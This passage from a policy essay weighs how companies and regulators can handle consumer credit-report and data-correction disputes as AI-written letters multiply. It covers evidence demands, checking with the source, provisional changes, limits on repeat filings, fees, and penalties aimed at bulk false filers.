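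Companies could **scale the evidence they require to the stakes**, asking for little to correct a postcode and much more to delete a $240,000 loan. This is sensible, but the largest errors do the most damage, so the people with the most to lose would face the heaviest demands. Some of them couldn't meet any demand, because the victim of a mix-up has no contract or payment record for a stranger's debt and can only say that she has never heard of it. Companies should accept any relevant evidence, and look for documents themselves when the person couldn't reasonably have them.

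Checking a correction with the source is the defence that makes the least work for honest people, since the company does the checking, and it is the hardest for a liar to beat. It fails if the company only compares two copies of the same mistake, as often happens in US credit disputes, so the company has to ask specific questions, such as whether a letter is genuine or whose signature is on a contract. Companies object to the expense, but the AI tools that make letters easy to write should also make it cheaper to read them and draft such questions.

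**Provisional changes** let a company act on a correction before it knows whether the correction is true. It can mark a debt as disputed or pause collection, then undo this if the correction turns out to be false. This protects honest people immediately, but it also protects liars for a few weeks, which may be enough. If a credit bureau hides a real debt for 30 days, the debtor can take out a mortgage in that time, and nobody can easily reverse the mortgage. Showing the debt with a "disputed" mark is safer than hiding it, though a cautious lender may hold the mark against an honest applicant.

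**Limits on repeat filings** save time when somebody keeps sending the same letter. They do most harm to people whose first dispute was never properly investigated, and there can be many of them, as the 24,000 Americans who succeeded after being screened out show. A fairer limit would apply only after a person had reviewed the evidence and given reasons, and would lift when new information arrived. Limits also don't help when each filing gets longer, as Schmitz and colleagues point out. Regulators under pressure, like companies, are tempted to restrict complaints. Critics have threatened legal action against the UK's data regulator, comparing its new system for sorting complaints to a "digital bin", according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026).

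Fees for filing corrections are quick to introduce, and Australia's government has considered bringing fees back for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of AI-generated ones. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such measures often make access less equal. A $30 fee is trivial to a firm that expects to clear a $3,000 debt, but an obstacle to someone who is short of rent. Refunding the fee when a correction proves right would help, but people would still need the $30 up front.

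Even small penalties can work if the checks are good. Suppose that removing a true debt would save a man $600 in interest. If the bureau accepts 20 percent of false disputes, filing one is worth $120 to him on average. At 1 percent it is worth $6, which is still reason enough to file when a chatbot writes the letter for free. If the bureau also catches one liar in five and fines each of them $50, filing would cost him $10 on average, more than the $6 he could expect to gain.

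Lies are hard to tell from mistakes, and the threat of a penalty may frighten off an honest person who isn't sure of her rights, like the housing applicant near Boston who didn't want to bother anybody. In February 2026, the CFPB added notices to its website that require people to attest that their credit-reporting complaint is true and that they disputed the problem with the credit bureau at least 45 days earlier. The National Consumer Law Center calls these pages menacing, and notes that about 30 percent of such complaints in 2024 concerned improper use of a report, which the dispute process isn't designed to fix. Regulators would do better to aim penalties at firms that file false disputes in bulk. A firm that has disputed thousands of accurate debts can't plausibly claim they were all honest mistakes, and regulators can punish it without threatening people who dispute a single debt.
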